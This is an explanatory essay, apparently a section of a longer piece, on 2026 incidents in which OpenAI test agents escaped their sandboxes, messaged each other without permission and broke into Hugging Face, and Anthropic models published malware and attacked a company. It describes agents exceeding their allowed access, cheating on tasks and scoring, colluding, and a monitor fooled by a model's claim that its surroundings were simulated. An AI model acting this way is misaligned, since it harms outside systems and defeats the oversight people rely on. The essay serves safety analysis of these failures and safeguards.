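OpenAI published this account on July 20. The same day, its investigators established that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

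### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents responsible were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet and from one another. But according to OpenAI's technical report, agents first communicated with each other without authorization in May, two months before the attack.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI then resumed the tests.

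By July 8, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19.

This sequence is close to what Yudkowsky's argument predicts. The July fix closed the routes that the security team knew about, but the agents still tended to look for such routes and found others within days. The fix also removed some of the evidence, a risk that critics of patching warn about. The security team was repairing a computer system, not editing a chatbot, but it did so without diagnosing the models' behavior.

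*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Platformer, their review found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

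### How much the missing safeguards would have helped

OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off these tests, which are meant to show what a model can do. It later built a test to measure how often the models would attack computer systems during such an exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and the software that normally surrounds them.

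If this result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that surface-level protections can work on capable agents. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own test, designed after the incident, and it does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software.

A hundredfold reduction may also be worth less with agents than with chatbots. If a chatbot harms people a hundredth as often, it harms a hundredth as many people. But when agents share what they find, a single success can be enough. If each of *n* agents has the same independent chance *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

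1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out, it is practically certain that at least one will. If a safeguard cuts each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one gets out falls to about 10%. Over ten such rounds of testing, it would be about 63%. The individual chances are invented, but the number of agents is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the experiments that led to the attack.

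This makes it important to catch the first success quickly. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That much warning would have been very useful, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then and now knows what to look for.

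### What OpenAI found in the models

After the alarm on July 19, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the main model involved, and delayed some training. It then identified four patterns behind the attack: the agents cheated, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

Part of the explanation was that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents had little chance of completing these tasks honestly, and they rarely gave up.

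Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorized communication also increased, and the company thinks it began when models generalized from exercises in which they were supposed to work together. These causes are plausible, but OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed", and it has not published a comparison with a model trained without it.

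An outside investigation might have tested these explanations, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the training causes, the safeguards and the company's planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI analysis that they considered unreliable. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had encrypted it and shut off research access. These restrictions were a sensible way to prevent more harm, but they also ruled out experiments that could have shown why the model behaved as it did.

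The investigators found that many agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A filter that only stopped agents from looking up answers would therefore have left much of the motive for the attack in place.

OpenAI required more safeguards before work resumed. It now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during all training and testing that involves tools. The company is also moving risky work into better-isolated sandboxes and rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In late August some research was slowly resuming, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

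### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, Anthropic began its review two days later, and the earliest incident it then knew of, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found an earlier incident, from January, which it had missed for about seven months.

The harm was real but limited. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted some records. A faulty setup had left the models online, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off the filters it puts on released models. The models still had their safety training, as Anthropic notes, so that training was not enough to stop them.

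In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a pause over rogue agents, after OpenAI.

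Before restarting the tests, Anthropic added a filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also told its testing partners to check that every task can be solved and to write clearer prompts. Partners should now tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. A model that is told it has no access and then finds some may conclude that the internet is part of a simulation.

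That change to the prompt would probably help some models more than others. When the researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, but Mythos 5 had barely responded to similar changes. The same surface-level patch could therefore work well on one model and badly on another, and the researchers needed a diagnosis to see the difference.

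### Which layers would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran its existing safeguards on the records of the three incidents it studied in depth. The cybersecurity filters from its public models would have blocked all three. A Claude Code check that judges each action before it happens would have blocked two. Neither normally runs during cybersecurity tests, because both would also block much of the legitimate testing.

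A third safeguard is a monitor, also a language model, that reviews records afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three, because it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claims that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

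This is a shared cause of failure, as in the shop, where the same false claim can deceive both the chatbot and its filter. The remedy is similar too, since the monitor did better when it relied on the model's actions rather than its explanation.

So the incidents are evidence for layers, but only layers that are running and do not share the model's mistakes. A developer can also mistakenly believe a layer is in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some of its contractors' traffic for eleven months.

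Monitoring and pauses limited some of the harm. OpenAI's pause confined its long-running model's failures to a small internal trial, and its alarm on July 19 eventually ended the agents' activity. But the alarm came eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that smaller failures would come first. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in reports on earlier models. OpenAI had about two months between the first unauthorized message and the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and did not act on others. The stakes rose gradually enough that someone could see the problem coming, but OpenAI did not strengthen its protections in time.

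### Whether earlier patching was to blame

Critics of patching could argue that these companies were unprepared because they had become used to correcting symptoms. OpenAI's July fix is the clearest example. Anthropic's case is less direct. It knew its models sometimes reasoned in a biased way, but it had not closely tracked the problem or measured it across training runs until it investigated these incidents.

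Other causes explain at least as much of what happened. Someone left an internet connection open, and some test tasks were impossible. Both companies had turned off safeguards for understandable reasons without replacing them, and an early warning at OpenAI did not reach the people who needed it. A company that had investigated every past fault of its chatbots could still have made all of these mistakes.

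In a training decision that had little to do with patches, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting boundaries, such as stopping when a task could not be done. It released the version without them because staff found it more pleasant to use and the difference in alignment scores was small. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

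Anthropic had also worked on diagnosis. In February it saw signs that a model was learning to cheat, so it rolled the model's training back three days and repaired the exercises so that the model would not learn to cheat again. By spring the company was creating exercises faster than it could check them, much like the teams in the capability trap. In response, it froze changes for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of the exercises until it had fixed them.

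That work probably helped. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Learning to cheat in training can therefore be enough to cause this kind of behavior, which lends some support to OpenAI's explanation of its own agents. The experiment does not explain the behavior of Mythos 5, which was one of the eight ordinary models.

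Some gaps in the explanation remain because the problem is hard. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed even about what it means for a model to believe something. Unlike the goblins, cases where a model rationalizes continuing an attack can't be found by searching for a word.

Within about two months, both companies had found dispositions that contributed to the incidents and had begun training against them, so there is only weak evidence that earlier patching had damaged either company's ability to diagnose its models. There is stronger evidence that patches alone are insufficient. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

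METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review deeper investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate the company's incidents, with access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may share confidential information.
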